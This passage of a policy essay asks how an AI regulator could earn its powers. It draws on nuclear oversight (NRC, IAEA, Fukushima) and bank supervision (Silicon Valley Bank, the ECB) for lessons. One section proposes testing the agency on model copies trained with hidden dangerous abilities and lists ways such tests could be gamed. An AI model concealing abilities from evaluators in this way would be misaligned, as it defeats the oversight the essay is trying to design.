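| Heightened oversight | One unsatisfactory area or three weak ones | An improvement plan, progress reports and regular calls |
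| Probation | Weaknesses that may reduce the protection of public health | The same, plus a public announcement and letters to the governor and Congress |
| Suspension | An inadequate programme that needs immediate action, but whose faults seem temporary | The NRC takes back authority for a time |
| Termination | An inadequate programme without good evidence that the state will fix it | The agreement ends |

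The chair can order the first two steps, but the commissioners must approve the others. Under Indiana's agreement, the NRC must normally give the state notice and a chance for a hearing before suspending or ending the agreement. In an emergency, the NRC can act without a hearing if the state has failed to contain the danger within a reasonable time.

Before Indiana joined, 40 states regulated about 16,000 licences, roughly 90% of the national total. In 2022, the NRC rated 34 of the 39 existing state programmes as compatible with its own and five as not compatible. The NRC's *Enhanced Oversight Status Chart* (2024) shows that by July 2024 no state was on probation but four were under heightened oversight.

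The reviewers who give these ratings watch people do the work they are legally responsible for, which is better evidence than a list of laboratories and plans. But the ratings do not prove that well-rated states have fewer accidents, and they could fail to predict performance in a crisis, as the pandemic scores did.

### Mississippi's failure and recovery

Mississippi had three weak areas in 2017, and the NRC began monitoring it. The state set up a group to write new procedures, and the NRC ended the monitoring in 2018. When reviewers returned in 2022, they found that staff were not following those procedures and that four of the six areas they examined were unsatisfactory.

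According to the NRC's review (2022), the programme had the equivalent of 3.8 full-time staff for about 244 licences. Three posts had been vacant for about 18 months, and only one inspector was fully qualified. In one case, staff had revealed the identity of someone who reported a concern.

The reviewers recommended that the NRC declare the programme "not adequate", the finding that can lead to suspension. The board's chair chose a milder rating, "adequate, but needs improvement", because the team had found no immediate danger and the state had begun to correct the problems. The milder rating was defensible, but the NRC also had a practical reason to be lenient. An average state has about 400 licences, while the NRC was directly responsible for about 1,800 nationwide, so taking over an average state would have increased its workload by more than a fifth.

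In September 2022, the commissioners put Mississippi on probation, only the second time they had done this to a state (NRC, 2023). The state kept its authority but had to follow an improvement plan and discuss its progress with the NRC every month. Early in 2023, reviewers rated four areas satisfactory and two weak (Federal Register, 2023). The probation ended that November.

By 2025 the programme had no vacancies and the equivalent of 8.5 full-time staff for 222 licences. Only two of its 105 high-priority and initial inspections were late (Kock 2025, *Mississippi Final IMPEP Report*). The NRC returned the state to routine oversight.

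Probation probably helped, but some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The state had hired a new director in November 2021, three months before the critical review. In Mississippi Agreement State Program's *Being on “NRC Probation”*, he also mentions a 25% increase in fees and warns that losing one key inspector or licence reviewer could cause trouble again.

Mississippi had about 64 licences for each full-time employee when it failed and 26 when it recovered. Indiana is starting with about 53. Judging by these ratios, Indiana's programme could be fragile if even one person left. It will not necessarily fail, because its staff may be better qualified and Mississippi hired extra people in case some left.

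Mississippi also went almost five years between full reviews, partly because of the pandemic. Frontier AI could change several times in that period, so an AI agency would need much more frequent checks.

Washington State has had more trouble recovering. It came under heightened oversight in 2022 and remained there after reviews in 2024 and 2025. Its director, Jill Wood, attributed late inspections partly to pay 35% below average and to turnover among supervisors, with eight between 2018 and 2024. The state had also tried to inspect more often than the NRC required, then lost the staff it needed to do so. The NRC could identify these problems but could not raise state salaries, which did not increase until July 2025. Wood also warned that oversight takes time away from the work and can drive people to leave.

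Other states have similar problems. NRC's *Meeting with the Organization of Agreement States* (2026) records a June meeting at which the organisation's chair, Sarah Sanderlin, described shortages of staff, training, experts and money. Some state employees help other states as contractors in their spare time, which she did not consider sustainable. Passing the initial test therefore does not ensure that a state will have the money to keep meeting the standard.

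### Why it helps to have a regulator in reserve

The NRC can safely make a state wait because a competent regulator oversees the materials in the meantime. In the earlier two-year example, a year's delay with little learning was worth only about +0.2, against +0.8 for an immediate start. If an experienced regulator had used the power during the wait, adding +1.0, the delay would have been worth about +1.2, making it the better choice.

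Having another regulator in reserve also makes it less risky to take a power away. If Mississippi had lost its authority, the NRC would have taken over licensing and inspecting the state's hospitals and factories. If an AI agency lost its powers and nobody could take over, companies would be left without oversight, so legislators might tolerate a poor agency for longer.

However, the experienced regulator does not always know more about new technology. Sanderlin told the commissioners that the states are now the experts on fusion machines. Washington and Massachusetts have already licensed commercial fusion companies, while the NRC published its draft fusion rules for comment only in February 2026. The states were due to help lead a review of the NRC's own materials programme in June 2026. A central AI regulator could also fall behind the agencies it supervised, so it would need regular outside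 reviews.

### The IAEA before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Before 1991, its routine inspections focused on the material and sites that governments declared. Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors were already visiting.

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in the country. Iraq still tried to hide its nuclear programme. It stripped enrichment equipment from two sites and denied inspectors access to the places where the equipment was hidden, according to a UN document reproduced by FAS. Even after making a fuller declaration that July, Iraq denied that its Al Atheer site was for developing and making nuclear weapons.

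In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, someone with experience of the Iraq inspections called them "dream conditions for verification". Those conditions ended when the inspectors withdrew in 1998. For the next four years, according to the Acronym Institute, the IAEA could only make an annual check of the uranium it had left under seal. The agency still knew how to inspect a weapons programme but no longer had the access to do so.

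Inspectors gained access another way in South Africa. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections there and in Iraq, recounts that in 1993 the South African government voluntarily disclosed a weapons programme it had already dismantled. Inspectors could check that account with the government's help, but they could not count on every government to disclose its programme voluntarily.

The IAEA's members approved a permanent expansion of its powers, the Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) begins its history of the preparations in 1991. Countries that accept the protocol must report more of their nuclear activity and trade. Inspectors can visit undeclared sites at short notice and take environmental samples, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.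 But the protocol is voluntary (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, *Additional Protocol Adopted*), so a government with something to hide can decline it.

The IAEA's failure in Iraq was only partly due to a lack of power. Its older agreements already allowed it to request special inspections beyond the declared sites, but it had not used this right to look for secret facilities. When it requested a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused. The legal right was therefore of limited use without information about where to look, willingness to act and a way to make governments comply.

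Making the IAEA's powers depend on its record could have gone badly wrong. Its inspectors might have scored very well on counting declared material, but those scores would not have measured their ability to find a hidden programme. If the IAEA had then lost powers for missing Iraq's programme, it would have been even less likely to find the next one.

### Limits on nuclear inspectors

The IAEA's wider access came with protections for the countries it inspects. The protocol requires the agency to maintain a strict system for protecting commercial, technological and industrial secrets, with rules for its staff and procedures for suspected breaches. A country can also limit what inspectors see to protect sensitive information, for example by covering equipment, provided the inspectors can still answer the question that prompted the visit.

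Countries have some say over who inspects them. The IAEA's governing board approves each inspector, and a country that has accepted the protocol has three months to reject the inspector. If it does not reply, the inspector is accepted automatically. Under the older agreements, the country had to accept each inspector explicitly, so a slow reply could hold up an appointment. The protocol also requires countries to issue any necessary visas within a month, and the visas must allow repeated visits for at least a year.

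An AI law could adopt the same approach. A company could object to an inspector who was about to join a rival, but silence would count as consent. A company that kept rejecting inspectors would have to justify its rejections to someone outside the agency.

### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had the power to inspect nuclear plants. But it belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear energy, and it depended heavily on the industry's expertise. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled its power supply, and three reactors melted down.

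The Japanese parliament appointed ten people, including scientists, doctors and lawyers, to investigate the accident. They held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, and concluded in July 2012 that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture. In a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, they called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. They traced the root causes to the organisations and the regulatory system rather than to any individual's competence.

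The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* found that regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, but the regulator, NISA, did not make the company prepare for one. The commission thought the regulators' lack of expertise had helped the industry capture them. Technical and institutional capacity are therefore harder to separate than a checklist suggests, since officials who cannot check a company's claims have little basis for overruling it.

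The inquiry also said that TEPCO had a "large influence" on the regulators (quoted in International House of Japan, *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, 2022). Reviewers running a capacity test before the accident could have checked for this by asking when NISA had last forced a company to make an expensive change that the company opposed.

In June 2012, shortly before the inquiry reported, Japan's parliament passed a law that abolished NISA and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The authority opened that September as an independent body attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the law restricts staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear energy. Many of the first staff came from NISA, so the authority began with much of the same expertise. In 2014 it absorbed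 a separate organisation of nuclear safety experts.

Japan's parliament gave the new authority its powers without first requiring it to prove itself. But almost all of the country's reactors were shut when the authority opened, and operators needed its approval under new safety standards to bring them back into long-term use. The first reactor to restart under those standards did so in August 2015. Keeping reactors shut gave the authority time to prepare, which partly served the purpose of a backup regulator, though Japan had to import more fuel in the meantime. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. This refusal, its first of that kind, is better evidence of its willingness to act than anything in its founding law.

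### Which of these cases AI resembles

AI has no equivalent of the NRC. CAISI and Britain's AISI have experience testing models but no regulatory powers, and the EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. A country that delays giving its AI agency powers will therefore usually have no experienced regulator to use them in the meantime. This weakens the Agreement State programme as an argument for delay, although its reviews and gradual penalties could still be useful.

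The US government has a reserve power of sorts in the export controls it used to stop Fable 5. But the officials who hold that power do not test models themselves, whereas the NRC has both the authority and experience doing the same work it hands to the states.

State AI laws could serve as a partial fallback, but OpenAI's plan might displace them before CAISSI is ready. The Agreement State programme suggests keeping the existing regulator in place until the new one has passed a review. The states have less expertise in frontier AI than the NRC has in nuclear materials, but they could at least keep existing legal duties in force.

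AI regulators' access to information looks more like the IAEA's before 1991. They mostly see what companies show them, and skill at testing submitted models won't reveal a model that a company conceals. This favours giving an agency rights to documents and inspections early, with strict confidentiality, instead of first requiring it to pass tests of capacity that depend on having those rights. A national AI agency would have an advantage over the IAEA, and over proposed international equivalents for AI, because companies within one country are easier to compel than sovereign governments.

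Japan's experience is the most relevant warning for CAISI. Like NISA, the centre belongs to a department that promotes business, and it depends on the companies it examines for access and some of its expertise. The power to block a release would not by itself make the centre willing to use that power against an important company, and a waiting period would not make it more independent unless Congress changed who controls it.

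The Agreement State model would fit better once one AI regulator had become competent. That regulator could hand some of its work to state agencies or private auditors, watch them test models, and take the work back if they did it badly. It would need to keep enough testers of its own to make taking the work back a credible option.

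## Whether supervisors use their powers: evidence from banking

Bank supervisors can examine nearly everything inside a bank and order it to change, but they don't always use these powers. Economists can study this because supervisors grade every bank, and later failures reveal some of the grades that were too generous. Banking therefore offers unusually good evidence on whether an agency with inside knowledge and legal authority will act.

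### How supervision works

A bank supervisor follows a large bank all year, whereas many regulators check a company from time to time against fixed rules. Bank examiners read internal reports, question staff at every level and meet managers regularly. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, assigned a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US banking groups. These teams mainly judge whether a bank manages its risks well, and examine the underlying figures when they doubt what managers tell them.

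Examiners put their criticisms in private letters. The Fed calls an ordinary criticism a "matter requiring attention" and a pressing one a "matter requiring immediate attention". If a bank is slow to fix the problem, its supervisor can negotiate a private agreement, then issue a public order, and eventually fine the bank or remove its managers. American examiners also give each bank a confidential CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, which covers its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A worse rating can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance.

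### The case for supervising AI developers

Peter Wills argues for treating AI developers this way in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. He defines supervision as strong rights to information combined with discretion over how to act on it. Under his proposal, the law would require companies to accept supervision before training models above a certain amount of compute. Supervisors would begin with regular reports, ask for more when something worried them, and spread good safety practices from one developer to another. They would also learn about models that a company uses only internally. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

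This approach also introduces powers in stages, but the legislature grants them all at the start and the staff begin with the mildest. Nobody has to certify that the agency is ready, and the agency learns from real cases. However, the public has to trust the staff to use the stronger powers when necessary.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills considers supervision justified only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third resembles a capacity requirement, since an agency that cannot understand the companies will not achieve much by supervising them. Wills also warns that supervisors may act arbitrarily, obstruct useful inventions, attract hackers, or defer to companies that can offer them far higher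 salaries. He calls for enough technical expertise and strong information security but does not propose a test of either.

Supervising five frontier developers on the Fed's scale, with a team of 15 to 20 for each, would take 75 to 100 staff. That is about as many people as CAISSI employs in total and at least twice as many as the AI Office has on its safety team.

Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent in September 2026, when he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, considers Anthropic's evaluators fundamentally different from bank supervisors. She told CNBC that bank examiners can halt a line of business, limit growth or force out managers, whereas Anthropic's evaluators can only investigate and report, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*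 (2026). She thinks evaluators whom a company picks and can ignore look much like an internal compliance department. She adds that bank supervisors failed to prevent major collapses and were often criticized afterwards for being too close to the banks.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) finds three things missing from Anthropic's plan: pay that does not depend on the company, a known series of escalating steps, and a power to act at the end of it. It proposes that developers pay into a common fund and give an outsider a contractual right to stop a few listed actions, such as a very large training run. It notes that American bank supervision also began by agreement, with the New York clearing house examining its member banks and able to expel those that failed, before statute took over.

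Unlike bank examiners, Anthropic's evaluators would be free to publish their findings with limited redactions. Research on banks suggests that this could be valuable.

### Powers held and powers used

The broadest comparison, *Bank Regulation and Supervision* (2004) by Barth, Caprio and Levine, found little benefit from strong powers alone. It used a survey of supervisors in 107 countries about their powers, such as whether they could suspend a bank's dividends or replace its managers. Countries whose supervisors had more of these powers did not have noticeably more efficient or stable banks. Banks did better where the rules made them disclose accurate information and gave private investors reason to watch them.

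In *Bank Supervision and Corruption in Lending*, Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006) examined whether strong supervisory powers could make lending more corrupt, since a powerful supervisor can press banks to lend to its friends or to politicians' friends. They used a survey of more than 2,500 firms in 37 countries, which asked whether corrupt bank officials made it harder to borrow. Stronger supervisory powers were not associated with less corruption, and in some comparisons they were associated with more. Strong disclosure rules were associated with less corruption, especially in countries with sound legal systems.

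Both results are correlations between countries. A government may strengthen its supervisors because its banks are already in trouble or corrupt, which would make the powers look less useful than they are. The surveys recorded which powers supervisors had, but not how often or how well they used them.

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser come closer to measuring supervision itself by using records of how Fed supervisors spend their time. The Fed divides the United States into 12 districts, and the largest banks in each receive extra attention. A medium-sized bank may therefore rank near the top in one district while a similar bank ranks much lower in another. When the researchers matched such banks, those with more attention had less risky loans, steadier results and less trouble in downturns, without lower growth or profits.

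This is better evidence of cause and effect than the international comparisons, because a bank's rank in its district depends partly on who its neighbours are. The inference still depends on the assumption that being large locally does not make a bank safer for reasons other than supervision. The apparent conflict with Barth and colleagues may reflect the difference between having powers and supervising closely. For an AI agency, the hours that competent staff spend on each company may matter more than the number of powers the agency has.

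### Lenient and strict examiners

Supervisors can also apply the same rules very differently. Many American banks have state charters, and since a 1994 law, state and federal examiners have usually taken turns inspecting them, every 12 or 18 months. Whose turn it is depends on the calendar, not on the bank's condition. If one set of examiners consistently gives the same banks lower ratings, the examiners are very probably the cause.

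Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners also upgraded banks more often, which undid some of the downgrades. The gap was widest for the management rating, where examiners probably have the most discretion. The earlier version of the study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with assets under $10 billion and ratings of 3 or better, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

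Banks responded to the stricter examiners by holding more capital and reporting more bad loans. Some seem to have improved their accounts shortly before a federal examination, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than the difference in ratings.

The design gives strong causal evidence about strictness, but the evidence of harm is weaker. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and banks with a wider gap between their state and federal ratings were more likely to fail later. These are correlations, and other differences between states or banks could explain some of them. In 2013 Agarwal and colleagues wrote that inconsistency harms regulation, but in the abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) they wrote only that it "may" do so.

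State examiners were most lenient relative to federal examiners when the local economy was weak. Local unemployment explained more of the gap than any other factor the researchers tested, and states with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. An earlier version of the paper by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) gave some role to capture by the industry, but a year later they found no support for corruption or for the idea that examiners are lenient with banks that might hire them. These explanations also rest on correlations, but they suggest that a supervisor can be lenient for a reason many voters would approve of, such as protecting local jobs. An AI agency might spare a national champion for the same reason, particularly during a slump.

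The 1994 law also illustrates a risk of sharing supervision. Before it, both state and federal examiners took part in every examination cycle at these banks. Agarwal and colleagues found that alternating them saved paperwork but made supervision more lenient than having the tougher examiner present every time. An AI agency that alternated with private auditors would need to check whether the auditors consistently judged the same companies more leniently than it did.

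Private-sector jobs can draw staff away from an agency even if the prospect of them does not corrupt examiners. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced careers through public CVs and found that more regulators leave for private firms during booms. This pattern would be a problem for an AI regulator, which would probably lose the most staff when companies were growing fastest and it had the most to supervise.

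### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 although its supervisors had criticised it repeatedly. It served technology start-ups and their investors, whose deposits mostly exceeded the insured limit. The bank held much of this money in bonds. Its assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value, and clients began to withdraw their cash.

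| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Weak credit controls and technology | Kept management at "satisfactory" and liquidity at "strong" |
| November 2021 | Basic flaws in planning for withdrawals | Issued six findings but postponed the annual rating |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | The same weaknesses | Cut the overall rating to "less than satisfactory" and planned a private agreement with the bank |
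| November 2022 | Poor modelling of interest rate risk | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Net client withdrawals of $49 billion so far that year | Warned senior officials that liquidity was the main exposure in a recession |

On 9 March 2023, clients withdrew over $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Supervisors had not finished drafting the agreement they had planned nearly seven months earlier.

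The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed. That was three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve (2023) announcement of its review. Twelve of the 31 were classed as urgent.

### Why the supervisors did not escalate

Supervisors delayed partly because they were reluctant to overturn an earlier rating. SVB moved to the Fed's programme for large banks in February 2021, after passing $100 billion in assets, but its previous supervisory team rated it satisfactory that May. The new team saw serious weaknesses in the autumn and considered a downgrade, but it and its superiors decided they did not yet have enough evidence to change a rating only a few months old.

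Staff also told the reviewers that the culture had changed after 2018, and that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before criticising them, although no written policy required this. In 2021 staff told SVB to expect a private agreement about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The planned agreement of 2022 had to pass through the San Francisco Fed, two groups at the Fed's board in Washington, and the California regulator.

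SVB's profits reassured supervisors, and so did signs that it was trying to fix its problems. The bank had no chief risk officer from April to December 2022. Supervisors could have cited this as a violation, but they held off because the bank was looking for a replacement. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* says they could also have recommended limits on the bank's risk-taking while it fixed its problems.

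SVB's supervisors lacked skill at important moments as well as the will to act, though the case is often treated as only a failure of will. While SVB was in the programme for smaller banks, one examiner typically covered several subjects, including liquidity and interest rates. When a larger team of specialists examined liquidity in 2021, it found that SVB fell short even of standards that applied to banks of every size. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how SVB handled interest rates, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. They delayed partly because they did not see how dangerous the weaknesses were.

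In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness disputed the Fed's view that supervisors had become too timid. The witness argued that they were "plenty assertive", but about processes and the wrong risks. The open findings partly support this, since at least 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems and data, while seven concerned the liquidity and interest rate risks that brought the bank down. But supervisors' timid handling of the liquidity findings is also documented, so both views could be right. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review, had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, and much of the review's criticism concerned policies he had inherited.

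Faster action might not have saved SVB. The Fed says only that higher requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient. But earlier limits on its growth or bond holdings would at least have given supervisors a firmer tool than another letter.

Something similar happened in Switzerland the same month. Its financial regulator, FINMA, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed over a weekend. FINMA later said it needed better powers as well.

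One remedy is to make escalation automatic. Since 1991, American law has required supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. This requirement did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, because the accounting rules kept most of the losses on its bonds out of the capital figures. An AI law could require the agency to act when a model passed a danger threshold, but it would work only if the threshold measured the right danger.

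### What SVB means for capacity conditions

Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) supervisors would probably have passed a capacity review. The Fed's board rates the work of its regional banks every year, and in 2022 it rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "strong". Board staff praised the team assigned to SVB for "superior ability". The board also took part in decisions about SVB, so it was partly assessing itself. Reviewers of an AI agency should come from outside it, and should ask what happened after the agency found something wrong.

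As SVB approached the $100 billion size threshold, supervisors avoided giving it closer attention early because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards to smaller banks. The Fed therefore assembled the new team after SVB had crossed the threshold. The team asked for 20 people in total and had 15 by the end of 2022. The Fed's inspector general found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth and complexity (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). Anthropic's framework would also use thresholds, which an AI company could pass even faster. An agency should be free to study a company before it crosses a threshold, even if the agency's stronger powers start afterwards.

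The Fed had also let supervision shrink relative to the industry. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of American banks rose by 37% while the Fed's supervisory staff fell by 3%, so each supervisor had about 41% more assets to watch. An AI law that fixed the regulator's headcount would likewise become outdated as the industry grew.

Supervisors can become more or less willing to act without any change in the law. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that federal banking regulators have adopted policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop these policies, partly because AI is creating new risks for banks. Supporters of such limits can argue that unchecked examiners may waste banks' time on paperwork, and the SVB findings partly support this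 argument.

### The European Central Bank's year of preparation

The European Central Bank (ECB) learned about the banks it would supervise before it began supervising them. After the euro crisis, governments decided to move supervision of the largest euro area banks from national authorities to the ECB. The law took effect on 3 November 2013 and set the transfer for 4 November 2014. The ECB could immediately demand information for a full review of the banks.

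The ECB's review examined 130 banks, which held about four-fifths of the euro area's banking assets. National supervisors and private auditors did much of the work, checking loan files and collateral values against common definitions. They found that the banks had overvalued their assets by about €48 billion. The ECB then tested whether each bank could survive a severe recession. It found 25 banks short of capital, by a total of €25 billion. By the time it published the results in October 2014, 12 of them had already raised enough to cover their shortfalls.

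The takeover was set for a fixed date, but the law let the ECB postpone it if it was not ready, and required it to report on its preparations every quarter. The ECB did not need the extra time. The arrangement gave the ECB a deadline but left it to judge its own readiness. National supervisors kept their powers in the meantime, so banks were still supervised during the year of waiting.

The review did not guarantee good supervision later. Spain's Banco Popular passed it but failed in 2017. But the ECB began with recent, comparable information about every important bank, which SVB's new supervisors did not have.

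An AI law could copy the ECB's timetable by giving an agency immediate rights to documents and model access, and setting a date a year later for its power to block releases to begin. The agency could spend that year examining every frontier developer with the same tests. Even a small agency could probably do this if it borrowed staff, as the ECB did, because it would have a handful of companies to examine instead of 130 banks. The power to postpone the start date would be safer with someone other than the agency or the industry, and with a limit on the length of the delay.

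### The Basel principles

The Basel Committee, which brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, sets international standards for bank supervision in 29 core principles, revised in 2024. One principle covers the supervisor's independence and resources. Under this principle, neither government nor industry should interfere in the supervisor's decisions. The supervisor's head should serve a minimum term, the law should set the grounds for dismissal, and the government should publish its reasons for any dismissal. The supervisor needs a budget that does not compromise its independence, salaries that attract and keep skilled staff, money for outside experts, and legal protection for staff who act in good faith. It should also compare the skills it has with those it will need.

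Teams from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank usually assess compliance as part of wider reviews of a country's financial system. They read the laws, interview officials and bankers, and look at how supervisors work in practice. They then grade each principle as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

CAISSI would do badly on the Basel standard's test of independence, because no statute sets a minimum term for its director or limits the grounds for dismissal. Congress could enact both protections before there is agreement on how to test AI models.

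High compliance grades do not guarantee safe banks, however. *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2011) compared countries' compliance with the principles to the riskiness of over 3,000 banks in 86 countries, and found no robust link for the overall score or its parts. This is another correlation between countries, and it may miss benefits that are hard to measure. The principles still describe protections that an agency is likely to need, but their total score, like the pandemic scores, would be a poor trigger for new powers.

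An assessor could also check an agency's willingness to use its powers by taking its last ten serious findings and counting the months until the company fixed each problem or the agency moved to a stronger measure. At SVB, the liquidity findings of November 2021 had been open for 16 months when the bank failed.

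## Writing the conditions into law

To make an agency earn a power, a legislature has to decide what counts as evidence of readiness, who judges it, and what happens if nobody does. A standard as vague as OpenAI's "sufficient" expertise would leave these decisions to whoever is in office.

### Evidence that an agency is ready

An assessor can look at what an agency has, how it is meant to work, or what it achieves. People on either side of the dispute can manipulate each kind of evidence.

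| Evidence | Example | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Technical staff, budget | Relabel generalists as AI experts, or freeze hiring just below the required number |
| Processes | Security accreditation, an appeals procedure | Write rules that nobody follows, or accredit one network and keep the secrets on another |
| Planted dangers | Finding hidden abilities in test models | Leak the answers, retake the test until lucky, or flag every model |
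| Agreement between teams | Two teams testing the same models separately | Let the teams compare notes, or choose easy models |
| Simulated intrusions | Outsiders trying to steal a file | Warn the staff, or forbid the methods a spy would use |
| Decisions on time | Share of reviews finished by the deadline | Approve models unread, or stop the clock by asking for more documents |

Inputs are the easiest to count, but the people who set the budget control them. If a law required 100 technical staff, a government that disliked the power could block it by keeping the agency at 99. A process requirement is harder to block by withholding money, but it is easier for the agency to fake. When the American export control bureau faced a demand for procedures, it responded with guides to data entry.

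Public documents mostly contain these two kinds of evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used such documents and 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against reading the results as a judgment of any country's capacity.

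Tests of results most closely resemble the agency's actual work. For example, an outside team could take a model with public weights, train some copies to have a hidden dangerous ability, and mix them with harmless copies. The agency would then have to identify the dangerous ones. The harmless copies prevent it from passing by flagging every copy.

The number of planted models matters because a weak agency can pass by luck. In the earlier example, a novice agency catches 20% of dangerous models and a competent one catches 60%. If the pass mark is four out of ten planted models, the competent agency passes about 95% of the time and the novice about 12%. But if the novice can try three times with new models, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 32%. With 20 planted models and a pass mark of eight, the competent agency passes 98% of the time and the novice 3%. An agency that catches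 40% on average would still pass more often than not, so the legislature has to decide whether a 40% catch rate is good enough.

Agreement between teams can be misleading in a similar way. If two teams each flagged 10% of models at random, they would agree on 82% of them, mostly because both would pass the same harmless ones. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

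The two random teams would score 0. If they agreed on 91% of models instead, they would score 0.5. Even a perfect score would not prove that they were right, since two teams with the same training can make the same mistakes.

None of these tests stays valid for long. The Council on Foreign Relations piece notes that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and that a one-time certificate fails when the systems keep changing. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends reviewing public bodies' AI governance every three or six months. It offers no data to support this, but the interval suits the pace of model releases better than the four years between nuclear programme reviews.

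### Who certifies readiness

The agency knows its own work best, but it has an obvious reason to exaggerate its readiness and might also understate it to avoid a politically dangerous job. A minister can decide quickly and answers to the public, but may want a particular model released or a power to use against a critic. Saying "not ready yet" also carries little political risk for a minister, because it sounds like a technical judgment.

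A legislature has more legitimacy than either, but it cannot run a technical test, and it can keep a power inactive by never voting on it. In the United States, approving a power through a new law would also require the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Audit offices are used to finding faults that managers have missed. Auditors told the export control bureau, for example, that it had lost track of its own checks. But audit offices would have to hire or borrow AI testers, and American law limits what the offices may decide. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not let the head of its audit office, the GAO, determine budget cuts that the president had to carry out, because Congress could remove that official. A law that let the GAO activate an agency's powers might meet the same objection. A safer law would have the GAO publish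 its findings and require an executive official to respond to them.

Foreign agencies have the testers that auditors lack. Christoph mentions an international network that is developing shared methods for evaluating AI. Its members, which include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, could build planted tests for one another. They might also be lenient with one another, particularly if one depended on another's goodwill for access to models, as Britain's AISI does.

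An assessor should hear from developers, because they have seen the agency's mistakes up close. But developers should not certify the agency, since that would give them a veto over their own regulation, and they should not pay for the test. The Council on Foreign Relations paper calls for only neutral money to fund the specifications of what "safe" and "tested" mean, and the same reasoning applies to specifying what "ready" means.

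No single certifier has both the skill and the independence. Foreign testers could reasonably build and run the technical tests, while an audit office checks that nobody cheated and publishes the results. The law would set the consequences of those results, which would take effect without the agreement of the government of the day.

### How the power starts

The same evidence can lead to different outcomes depending on the legal form, mainly because of what happens when nobody acts.

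| Legal form | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic start after a passed test | The power stays off | Opponents can delay the test |
| Ministerial order | The power stays off | A minister can refuse without ever saying so |
| Start on a date unless the agency is found unfit | The power starts | An unready agency may start because nobody checked |

Every extra approval a power requires can delay it. Suppose a power needs a budget, a passed test and a minister's signature, and each has an 80% chance of being in place within two years, independently of the others. The power then has only about a 51% chance of starting in that time.

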